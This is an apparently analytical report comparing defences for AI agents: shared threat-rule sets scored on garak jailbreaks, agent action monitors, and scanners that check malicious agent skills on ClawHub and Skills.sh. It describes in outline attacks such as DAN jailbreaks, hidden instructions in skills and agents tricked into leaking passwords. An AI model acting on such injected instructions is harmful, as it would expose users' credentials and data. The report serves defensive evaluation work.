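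It also matters whether Lin wrote the rules from the collections that score them. Several signs suggest that he did so for garak:

- The README describes its rule categories with garak's own names for families of attack.
- It attributes the fall from 98.0% to 97.2% to the retirement of one rule, which it calls "a garak DAN variant". DAN is a well-known jailbreak. The fall amounts to about five prompts that no other rule caught.
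- It concedes that patterns miss new kinds of attack "not present in the training corpus".

This doesn't prove that he wrote rules from the same 650 prompts, and any maintainer would want rules against well-known public attacks. But the README doesn't mention setting aside any prompts for testing, so the 97.2% is best read as the share of known jailbreaks that ATR covers. It may greatly overstate the share of new ones the rules would catch.

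### One maintainer and a weekly copy

Lin alone decides what goes into ATR. According to the README, the project plans a steering committee with nine seats, all vacant in the June version. The funding page describes the project as one maintainer's "nights and weekends" and shows a balance of $0.00. A second maintainer is to join if donations reach $8,000 a month. Snyk's *agent-threat-rules*, an automated assessment of the software package, nevertheless rates its maintenance as healthy. It uses signs such as how recently the package was updated, so the rating would not reflect Lin stopping work until some time afterward.

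Companies can also pay from $20,000 to more than $200,000 a year for a named contact, updates within 24 hours when someone publishes a relevant vulnerability, and rules written jointly with the project. The rules stay free under the MIT licence, so this restricts non-paying users less than Snort's 30-day delay does. There could still be a conflict of interest if a paying company helped to write a rule that flagged a competitor's product, and at present only Lin could settle it.

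Organisations add themselves to the list of adopters of Agent Threat Rules (ATR), and the project doesn't approve entries beforehand. The most important entries, including those for Cisco's Skill Scanner and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, are easy to check because they link to changes that those projects accepted into their code. But an accepted change doesn't show how many people run the rules or what happens when a rule matches. An earlier version of ATR's website used the slogan "Each merge is irreversible adoption," which equated accepted changes with actual use.

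Microsoft's toolkit started with 15 rules from Agent Threat Rules (ATR) on 13 April 2026. On 26 April it added 287 more, along with a program that copies updates every week. Unless someone at Microsoft reviews each update, a faulty rule could reach the toolkit automatically, and its correction might take another week. Details also go wrong when people copy them by hand. FINOS's *Agent Threat Rules (ATR)*, an entry in a governance framework for the financial industry, gives ATR's licence as Apache-2.0.

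ATR's README presents one episode as a model of fast response. On 7 May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two vulnerabilities in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. Early on 11 May, Microsoft's Copilot coding agent proposed tests for the Agent Governance Toolkit, written on the assumption that ATR could detect attacks on these vulnerabilities. ATR published two new rules 2 hours and 16 minutes later, which matched two of the four test cases.

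This was quick, but the time is counted from the proposed tests, which came four days after the disclosure. Rules written this quickly can also have gaps, and these missed half of the cases that prompted them. Releasing a partial rule immediately makes sense if the maintainer keeps working on it and consumers know that it is partial. The README states the gap, but a product that copies the rules automatically may not include the warning.

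### When harmful and harmless actions look the same

Some attacks may be impossible to catch with rules, however many a maintainer writes. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, gives the example of an agent that reads a stored password. An engineer may need the password to repair a program, but an attacker may trick the agent into running the same command to steal it. A rule that checks only the command must either block both or allow both. Yang calls such threats "semantic" and contrasts them with "lexical" threats, which contain text that almost never appears in harmless commands.

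The argument holds for identical commands, but it also applies to a language model that sees only the command. The model would need more information to tell the two cases apart, such as the task the user set. Yang claims more broadly that patterns also fail when the commands differ slightly, such as in where they send data, because attackers can use an approved destination or phrase the request another way. This is plausible, but only a test can show how often patterns fail this way.

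Yang started with 170 existing rules and 189 actions that nobody had used to develop them. He then used separate development data to write more rules for cloud services, server management and automated software builds. He compared both versions of the rule set with a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, acting as a judge. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Type of action | Yang's label | Existing rules | With extra rules | Model judge |
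|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | Lexical | 73 | 77 | 82 |
| Files and settings | Mixed | 50 | 58 | 79 |
| Cloud accounts and secrets | Mixed | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Outgoing network traffic | Semantic | 52 | 65 | 83 |
| Automated builds | Semantic | 36 | 48 | 96 |
| Software packages | Semantic | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Monitoring and other hard harmless cases | Semantic | 59 | 59 | 78 |
| Databases | Semantic | 29 | 29 | 86 |
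| All 189 actions | | 48 | 56 | 85 |

In Yang's table, two of the five semantic categories improved by 12 or 13 points with the extra rules, although his text says that none changed. The other three did stay the same, but this is limited evidence that extra rules can't help there, because the ones he added were mainly about other subjects. Rules written for databases might have improved the database score. Each category also has only about 24 actions, so a single verdict changes the score by about four points.

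The accuracy figures understate how much the extra rules helped. The rules reduced the share of dangerous actions that got through from 52.9% to 33.3%, and the false-positive rate stayed at 22.4%. The model judges still did much better. The best three, from two companies, scored between 83.6% and 85.2%, with false-positive rates from 0% to 6.9%. Two weaker models scored 75.7% and 69.8%.

Yang's rules had scored 95.4% on an older set of 630 actions, which the project had used when patching the rules. The best model scored 91.0% on that set. The rules' fall to 48.1% on new material is a good reason to distrust any rule set's score on attacks its author has already seen, including ATR's score on garak.

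Combining the two methods helped only when the rules suited the material. On the older set, Yang let Claude Sonnet 4.6 make a verdict stricter when the model was confident. Missed dangerous actions fell from 6.1% to 0.9%, and false positives stayed at 2.1%. On the new set, a similar combination scored about 78%, worse than a good model alone, because the rules' false positives carried over.

Yang worked alone and wrote both the argument and the rules used to test it, so a more determined rule writer might have written better ones. A second person relabeled the 189 actions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels largely agreed. But the actions came from a curated collection with many attacks, so these percentages don't predict how well either method would work on live traffic.

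### Rules that remember what happened earlier

A rule can use more information than the text of one command. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a company in which an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts some of it in a budget report, and a sales agent emails the report to a customer. Each step looks ordinary, and a rule that checks only the email cannot detect that the report contains salaries.

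OpenAgentFlow puts one shared check in front of all the agents. It converts every action, whether a tool call or a tap on a phone screen, into a common record that includes the agent, the target, the content and the session. The check then has up to four stages:

1. Written rules cover what each agent may do and which actions are especially risky. They can allow, deny or rewrite an action, or require a review.
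2. The system compares the content with sensitive information that any agent read earlier in the session. In the payroll example, it could recognise the salaries in the email.
3. A semantic check assesses actions that the first two stages didn't settle.
4. A final stage decides the cases that are still unclear or need a review.

The same shared rule can behave differently today in Claude Code, Codex and Docker's toolkit, and the common record could fix this. Chen and colleagues also showed that a new rule takes effect for all the agents without any change to the agents. But a faulty rule would spread just as quickly, as CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's did.

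In a controlled test of 300 cases that its rules were supposed to cover, OpenAgentFlow made the right decision in 94.00% and blocked 95.35% of attacks. Another test, which the developers could less easily influence, used 1,220 cases derived from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. OpenAgentFlow's accuracy was 97.62% and its recall 96.59%, and it wrongly intervened in 1.96% of the safe cases. If it made errors independently at that rate on every action, a 50-action task would have about a 63% chance of at least one wrong intervention.

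The results don't isolate what written rules contribute, since the later stages can assess meaning. The system also checks only actions that pass through it, and it can't account for a user's intentions unless someone has recorded them. It couldn't distinguish two identical requests for a password unless something earlier in the session set them apart. The rules are also shared only among one organisation's agents, and that organisation can decide what counts as sensitive. A rule set for many organisations would have to leave that decision to each of them.

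### Scanning skills before installation

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested several scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. For scanners that only counted alerts, they used 560 other skills to choose the number of alerts needed to call a skill malicious. They also built their own system, which combines general YARA and similar rules, a test run of the skill in a sandbox, and language models that assess the evidence.

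| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor (Microsoft) | 26 | 17 |
| General YARA rules | 73 | 49 |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues' system | 68 | 5 |

The general YARA rules produced an average of 106 alerts on harmless skills and 60 on malicious ones. Most of these rules are meant to find malware in ordinary files, and a useful skill may contain plenty of code that resembles malware. Cisco's scanner, which was written for skills, caught just as many malicious ones and flagged fewer harmless ones, but it still flagged more than half of the harmless skills.

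Adding a language model to Cisco's scanner made both results worse. However, the researchers used a small model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, and they also judged skills differently. They counted a skill as malicious after a single alert when the scanner ran without the model, but used the scanner's own verdict of safe or unsafe when it ran with the model. The test shows that adding a model doesn't automatically reduce false positives, but a stronger model might well do so.

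The researchers' own system gives a clearer picture, because they varied the evidence while keeping the same models:

| Evidence the models received | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Harmless skills flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's content only | 54 | 21 |
| Content and rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| Content and sandbox results | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

Rule matches made the models much more reluctant to call a skill malicious, so they missed twice as many malicious skills. The trial run helped most, and once the models had its results, the rule matches helped them catch five more malicious skills with no additional false positives. This suggests that rules are more useful as one piece of evidence than as a verdict, though the researchers ran each skill only once and another run might give different results.

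One of the five false positives was a research tool with instructions for the user to download and run the supplier's installer. The tool also sends an access key to the service the key belongs to. Malicious skills do both too. Another 200 skills in the full collection count as harmless only because they came from a curated list, so some of the test's "false positives" may be malicious. The researchers also didn't test skills designed to evade their system.

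Malicious skills made up 57% of this test, far more than would be expected in a public registry. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two registries and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious. They first searched for suspicious patterns, which narrowed the set to 4,287 skills. They then ran those in isolated containers with fake passwords, and two researchers reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious.

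Even if Cisco's scanner caught all 157 confirmed malicious skills, they would make up only 1.1% of the skills it flagged. In the test by Truong-Le and colleagues, the same scanner's precision was 69%. Most of that difference would be expected from the low base rate, since only 0.16% of the skills were confirmed malicious. At that rate, only about 1.6% of flags would be correct even for the system with just five false positives.

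Liu and colleagues found three common causes of the scanner's false positives:

- It couldn't tell a dangerous function from a harmless one with a similar name. One rule, meant to catch code that runs other code, also matched a standard function for preparing text searches.
- It treated documentation and test files like working code, so a made-up password in an example looked like a leak.
- It flagged routine maintenance, such as deleting temporary files after installing software.

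A maintainer could fix much of this by limiting rules to certain file types and adding exceptions. But the 1.1% also depends on a strict definition of malicious. Liu and colleagues reviewed a sample of 413 suspicious skills that they hadn't confirmed as malicious, and judged that 93.2% contained malware whose trigger didn't occur during the 60-second trial. If that is right, the registries held about 4,000 malicious skills instead of 157, and many of the scanner's apparent mistakes may have been correct detections.

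A single publisher produced 85 of the study's 157 confirmed malicious skills by imitating different brands. All 85 shared the same 26 lines of text, so one signature could have caught them all until the publisher changed those lines. The remaining attackers were more varied, and 84% of all the malicious elements were in the skills' written instructions, where wording is easy to change.

### Listing what an agent is for

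*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues at Uber, 2026) directly tested Ranum's proposal to list permitted things instead of forbidden ones. It compared the two approaches for four imaginary AI assistants that handle office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. Each list describes kinds of request, and a language model reads it before deciding whether to allow a message. This avoids the problem of rewording, which defeats ATR's patterns, so the test compares the two kinds of list more than it tests pattern matching.

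| What the model received | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the assistant | 85.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% |
| A blocklist | 71.2% | 87.2% | 14.5% |
| A refined allowlist | 95.9% | At least 96.8% | 93.5% |

The blocklist did reasonably well against attacks. Most of its poor result comes from out-of-scope requests, which the assistant isn't meant to handle, such as asking the banking assistant to book a flight. The blocklist's 14.5% matters much less to a company that doesn't mind if its banking assistant occasionally talks about flights.

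Adding the blocklist to the refined allowlist caught slightly more unwanted messages, but it also raised the share of legitimate messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 94.9%. Adding a blocklist can therefore make a good guardrail worse, even when the same team writes both lists.

The comparison favours the allowlist because the researchers labelled the test messages using the guardrail's own allowlist. They also refined the allowlist by studying its mistakes. If a real user made a reasonable request that the allowlist's author hadn't thought of, this test would count blocking it as correct.

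Uber's method for writing the allowlist is a practical answer to the objection that nobody can list every legitimate use. A model first reads the agent's code and infers the agent's purpose. The guardrail then runs on real traffic without blocking anything, and the team adds legitimate requests the list missed. The method suits assistants with a narrow job, but it limits what companies can share. Another company could reuse Uber's descriptions of attacks but would need its own allowlist.

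## Scanner verdicts in public marketplaces for agent skills

Public marketplaces scan the skills they list, and the results can decide whether anyone finds or installs a skill. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that went viral in early 2026, hosts skills itself. Skills.sh, from the software company Vercel, indexes skills that developers keep on GitHub. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that scanners classed 46.8% of ClawHub's skills and 23% of those on Skills.sh as suspicious or worse. Yet Liu and colleagues could confirm only 0.16% of the skills in the two registries they studied as malicious.

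### What a flag does to a listing

ClawHub changed its policy several times during 2026. In February, VirusTotal's verdict alone determined what happened to a skill. The verdict came from Code Insight, a language model that VirusTotal uses to review the whole package. OpenClaw approved benign skills automatically, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It repeated the scans daily in case a clean skill turned malicious.

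By June, ClawHub was running three scanners before it published a skill:

- VirusTotal runs its antivirus engines on the skill's files, mainly to find known malware.
- ClawHub's static analysis searches text and code for risky patterns, such as destructive delete commands. It resembles a shared rule set more than the other two do.
- SkillSpector, from the chip company NVIDIA, combines fixed checks with a language model. It looks for hidden instructions, excessive permissions, and differences between what a skill claims to do and what it does.

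A language model called ClawScan then read all three results, along with the skill's origin and history, and gave a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenClaw treated SkillSpector's findings as advice, so they didn't block a skill on their own.

OpenClaw's current policy, described in *Security Audits*, gives each finished audit a status of Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. A separate risk level describes how much power the skill has when used as intended. The installer refuses malicious releases, but it prints a summary and continues for those that need review.

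The scanners have changed too. ClawHub added A.I.G, from the Chinese company Tencent, which OpenClaw listed alongside VirusTotal in an earlier version of the policy. In the current version, OpenClaw no longer includes VirusTotal in the public audit or among the evidence ClawScan considers, and gives no reason for the change.

OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* tells publishers whose skills ClawHub blocks to download the scan results, fix the listing and upload a new version. This may frustrate a publisher blocked by mistake, who has nothing to fix. ClawHub can lift a hold once it confirms a false positive, and banned users can appeal through a form. On an older page, OpenClaw also let owners request a new scan of a single skill. Some account penalties can now be automatic if a publisher still exceeds a threshold after a warning.

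Skills.sh publishes separate audits from three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk. SkillSafe reports that the site's audit interface can return results from two more, Runlayer and ZeroLeaks. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the site hides malicious skills from its leaderboard and search results. Anyone with a direct link can still open a hidden skill's page, where a warning appears before installation.

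### How little the scanners agree

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared ClawHub's three scanners on the latest public versions of 67,453 skills as of 31 May 2026. It counted a skill as flagged if a scanner labelled it suspicious or malicious. Four of the six researchers work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, and the other two work for the OpenClaw Foundation.

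One of the two measures of agreement was the Jaccard index, which is the number of skills both scanners flag divided by the number that at least one of them flags. If two scanners each flag 10 out of 100 skills and 5 skills are on both lists, they flag 15 different skills together, so the index is 5/15, or 33%. The index ignores skills that neither scanner flags.

Cohen's kappa includes those skills but corrects for chance. The scanners in the example agree on 90 skills, 5 that both flag and 85 that neither does. If each had picked its 10 skills at random, they would still have agreed on about 82% of the total (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is the share of the remaining 18 points that they achieved:

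```
kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44
```

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa for ClawHub's scanners was close to 0. The last column gives the highest Jaccard index the pair could have reached, given the number of skills each scanner flagged.

| Pair of scanners | Flagged by both | Flagged by either | Jaccard | Kappa | Highest possible Jaccard |
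|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 9,073 | 6.5% | 0.054 | 84.9% |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 34,795 | 9.4% | 0.045 | 15.9% |
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 33,779 | 10.4% | 0.082 | 13.5% |

VirusTotal and static analysis gave the same result for 87% of skills, but both flag only a minority, so they would often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

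SkillSpector's Jaccard figures are low partly because it flagged 48.7% of all skills, more than seven times as many as static analysis. Even if it had flagged every skill that static analysis did, their Jaccard figure would have been only 13.5%. It flagged 79% of those skills, when about 49% would be expected by chance. VirusTotal and static analysis disagree more clearly, because they flagged similar numbers of skills but mostly different ones.

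### Verdicts that partly derive from the scanners

Koc and colleagues also compared the scanners with ClawScan's final verdicts.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | By static analysis | By SkillSpector | By none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

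VirusTotal flagged most of the malicious skills and few of the suspicious ones, while SkillSpector did the reverse. Koc and colleagues conclude that VirusTotal detects malware in a skill's files and that SkillSpector detects skills that have too much power or don't explain what they do.

This may be true, but the table can't establish it, because ClawScan had the scanners' results when it gave its verdicts. If ClawScan treats a VirusTotal hit as evidence of malware and a SkillSpector finding as advice, the same pattern could appear even if neither scanner were any good. Koc and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that SkillSpector and ClawScan both use language models and may share biases.

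Missing data could also explain some of SkillSpector's low score on malicious skills. The researchers counted skills without a result as unflagged, and 1,247 had no usable SkillSpector result. If many of the 192 malicious skills it didn't flag were among them, the 6.8% score is a poor measure of what it can detect.

The verdicts are better evidence of how ClawHub uses its scanners than of how accurate the scanners are. Of the skills that VirusTotal flagged, ClawScan called 35% clean and only 3% malicious, so it didn't just repeat VirusTotal's results. It also called 50 skills malicious that no scanner had flagged, based on other evidence such as their origin. The scanners' agreement with one another doesn't depend on ClawScan's verdicts. But to find out how often a scanner is right, someone has to judge the skills without seeing its results.

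### What two human reviewers found

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) did this for a small sample from ClawHub. In June 2026, 61,990 skills had results from VirusTotal, static analysis and a language-model scanner. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them but all three flagged only 446, so they disagreed on the other 23,702. Nearly all the flags marked skills as "suspicious". The language-model scanner called 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

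For the audit, Xiong and Zhang needed skills whose files they could reproduce exactly, and only 276 qualified. Two reviewers examined 180 of these without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements and settled on 69 that deserved a flag. A flag meant that the skill raised a definite concern that a person should review, which is a much broader standard than "malicious".

The table gives the results, weighted to represent all 276 skills. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of acceptable skills that the scanner did not flag.

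| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67.40% | 61.06% | 81.28% |
| Static analysis | 74.84% | 21.67% | 95.38% |
| VirusTotal | 50.74% | 25.11% | 84.54% |

Static analysis rarely flagged an acceptable skill but missed almost four fifths of the skills it should have flagged. The 95% interval for its precision is wide, from 57% to 92%.

Combining the scanners would have helped little. The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills deserved a flag, and that no scanner flagged about 37 of those. Rejecting every skill that any scanner flagged would therefore have caught about 65% of the skills that deserved a flag, compared with 61% for the language-model scanner alone, and would have raised the false-positive rate from 19% to about 31%.

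These 276 skills aren't typical of ClawHub. The same rates imply that VirusTotal flagged about 19% of them, but it flagged about 8% of the whole registry. The audit also can't show how well VirusTotal detects malware, because the reviewers looked for a much wider range of problems.

The sample was small partly because outsiders had lost access to ClawHub's records. Between March and June, the public repository of skill files became inaccessible, so Xiong and Zhang could use only skills that still matched their March copy. ClawHub also stopped providing the text of user comments. EasyList's public history let researchers trace individual mistakes back for years, which outsiders will find much harder to do for ClawHub.

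Users aren't doing much of the checking either. ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days, and 77.86% of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment. Almost all had an automated review status. 85% of the readable skills contained text that suggested a privileged action, such as running shell commands or using the network. The patterns used to detect this text are broad enough to match an ordinary web address, so the figure measures how much there is to review more than how much is dangerous.

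Xiong and Zhang also found that none of seven simple features, including downloads and stars, consistently predicted which skills would stay listed. Skills with more downloads were more likely to disappear in the March data but more likely to stay listed in the June data, and the relationship reversed again among the older skills. A marketplace that built these features into a permanent trust score could soon be relying on a pattern that no longer held. Xiong and Zhang recommend showing users the date and method of each review and the version of the skill it covered, and marking unreadable skills as unknown instead of clean.

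### Reading the repository around a skill

A scanner that examines only the skill may lack information that would explain the skill's behaviour. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Three were the marketplace's own (Gen, Socket and Snyk), and the other two were Cisco's scanner and an analysis by a GPT model. At least one flag was raised on 8,402 skills. Of these, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

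The researchers then examined 2,887 of the skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT analysis had rated high-risk, together with their GitHub repositories. A language model read up to 200 lines from the skill's instructions and the project's README file, plus excerpts from up to three other files. It assessed whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project itself looked malicious. A request for cloud passwords, for instance, is less alarming in a project for managing cloud servers. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, remained suspicious. The check cost less than a cent per skill.

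The 0.52% figure counts the 15 skills that fitted their repositories but whose repositories looked suspicious, so it shouldn't be read as the share of these skills that were malicious. A harmful skill in an unrelated, innocent project might not be counted, and the author of a malicious skill may also have written the README that makes it look legitimate. As a check, two people reviewed 18 repositories and judged them all benign, but a sample that small could easily miss a problem that affects one repository in ten.

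Missing context probably causes many false positives. Snyk's *vercel* (2026) failed a skill for exposing passwords, although the ones it cited, such as "gho_test_token_admin", look like placeholders in example commands.

### Why the scanners disagree

Inaccurate scanners explain part of the disagreement. In Xiong and Zhang's audit, about half of the skills that VirusTotal flagged were acceptable to the reviewers, and almost a quarter of the skills without any flag deserved one. The three scanners together also didn't catch far more than the best one alone, as they should have if each were good at its own speciality.

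The scanners do have different tasks, however. OpenClaw warned in February that a virus signature wouldn't detect a skill that uses ordinary language to tell an agent to do something harmful. This limitation accounts for much of the difference between VirusTotal and SkillSpector. It is a weaker explanation for the small overlap between VirusTotal and static analysis because both examine a skill's files, although static analysis looks for risky code patterns and VirusTotal looks for known malware.

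Scanners sometimes detect the same feature in a skill but rate its risk differently. On 6 May 2026, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *vercel-skill* (2026) rated a skill safe, while noting that it reads outside content that could contain malicious instructions. The same day, Snyk's *vercel-skill* (2026) rated the same skill a medium risk because it reads such content. A single company's label can also be hard to interpret. Socket's *vercel-automation* (2026) has the label "Malware" next to an explanation that there are no "obvious malware indicators".

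ClawHub uses "malicious" more broadly than many users might expect. ClawScan applied the label to a browser skill that openly promoted ways around websites' bot checks, even though the skill might not harm the person who installs it. SkillSpector gave a risk score of 100 to another skill, which copies a user's meeting notes through their existing login, but ClawScan rated that skill clean because its behavior matches its stated purpose.

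The meaning of a scanner's result can also change over time. VirusTotal failed 36.2% of the ClawHub skills that Holzbauer and colleagues checked in early 2026, but only 7.75% in the data from the end of May. The earlier figure may reflect verdicts from Code Insight and the later one mostly detections by antivirus engines, although ClawHub's enormous growth in between could also explain some of the difference.

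All three explanations have some support, but differences in definition probably matter most, since most flags mean only "suspicious" and each scanner sets its own threshold for that label. Koc and colleagues suggest that human reviewers record a skill's purpose, behaviour, access and other properties separately. Researchers could then test each scanner on the property it was built to assess.

### Blocking on one flag, any flag or a majority

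The table uses counts from Koc and colleagues to show how several simple blocking rules would have affected ClawHub in May 2026. "Malicious" and "clean" are ClawScan's verdicts, so the table compares each rule with the registry's decisions and doesn't measure accuracy.

| Block a skill if flagged by | Skills blocked | Malicious skills blocked, of 206 | Clean skills blocked, of 41,743 |
|---|---|---|---|
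| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 150 | 1,847 |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 14 | 13,633 |
| Any of the three | 35,600 | 156 | 15,273 |
| At least two of the three | 6,447 | At most 34 | At most 1,562 |

Blocking on any flag would have removed more than half of the marketplace. Counting one flag against everything a developer publishes would do even more damage. On Skills.sh, 19% of skills had a flag from at least one of the marketplace's scanners, but 46% of repositories contained a flagged skill. According to an undated copy of ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, a single malicious match in static analysis hid all of a publisher's skills until an administrator intervened.

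A majority rule would have blocked far fewer clean skills but missed most of the malicious ones. The 206 malicious skills received 190 flags, spread over 156 skills, so at most 34 can have had more than one. Voting works best when all the scanners check for the same problem. If only one scanner is designed to detect a problem, the others will outvote it. In practice, the rule would mostly block skills flagged by SkillSpector and another scanner, since SkillSpector flagged 98% of the skills with two or more flags.

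Using VirusTotal alone looks like the best choice in the table, but ClawScan relied partly on VirusTotal to decide which skills were malicious. The human audit gives much less reason than the table does to block every skill VirusTotal flags. SkillSpector's findings are also a poor basis for automatic blocking. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) used SkillSpector's fixed checks to block 9 of 10 bad skills they had planted, but none of the tool's 276 serious findings on the skills and settings they had collected turned out to be malicious.

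A marketplace can reasonably block a skill on a single flag if it has tested that kind of flag and found it reliable. A match with known malware may meet that standard. If a flag shows only that a skill is powerful, a warning is more appropriate. ClawHub can make this distinction because it keeps status and risk level separate, but if it has stopped using VirusTotal, it now depends on its other scanners and ClawScan to find malware. The public data don't show how well they do so.
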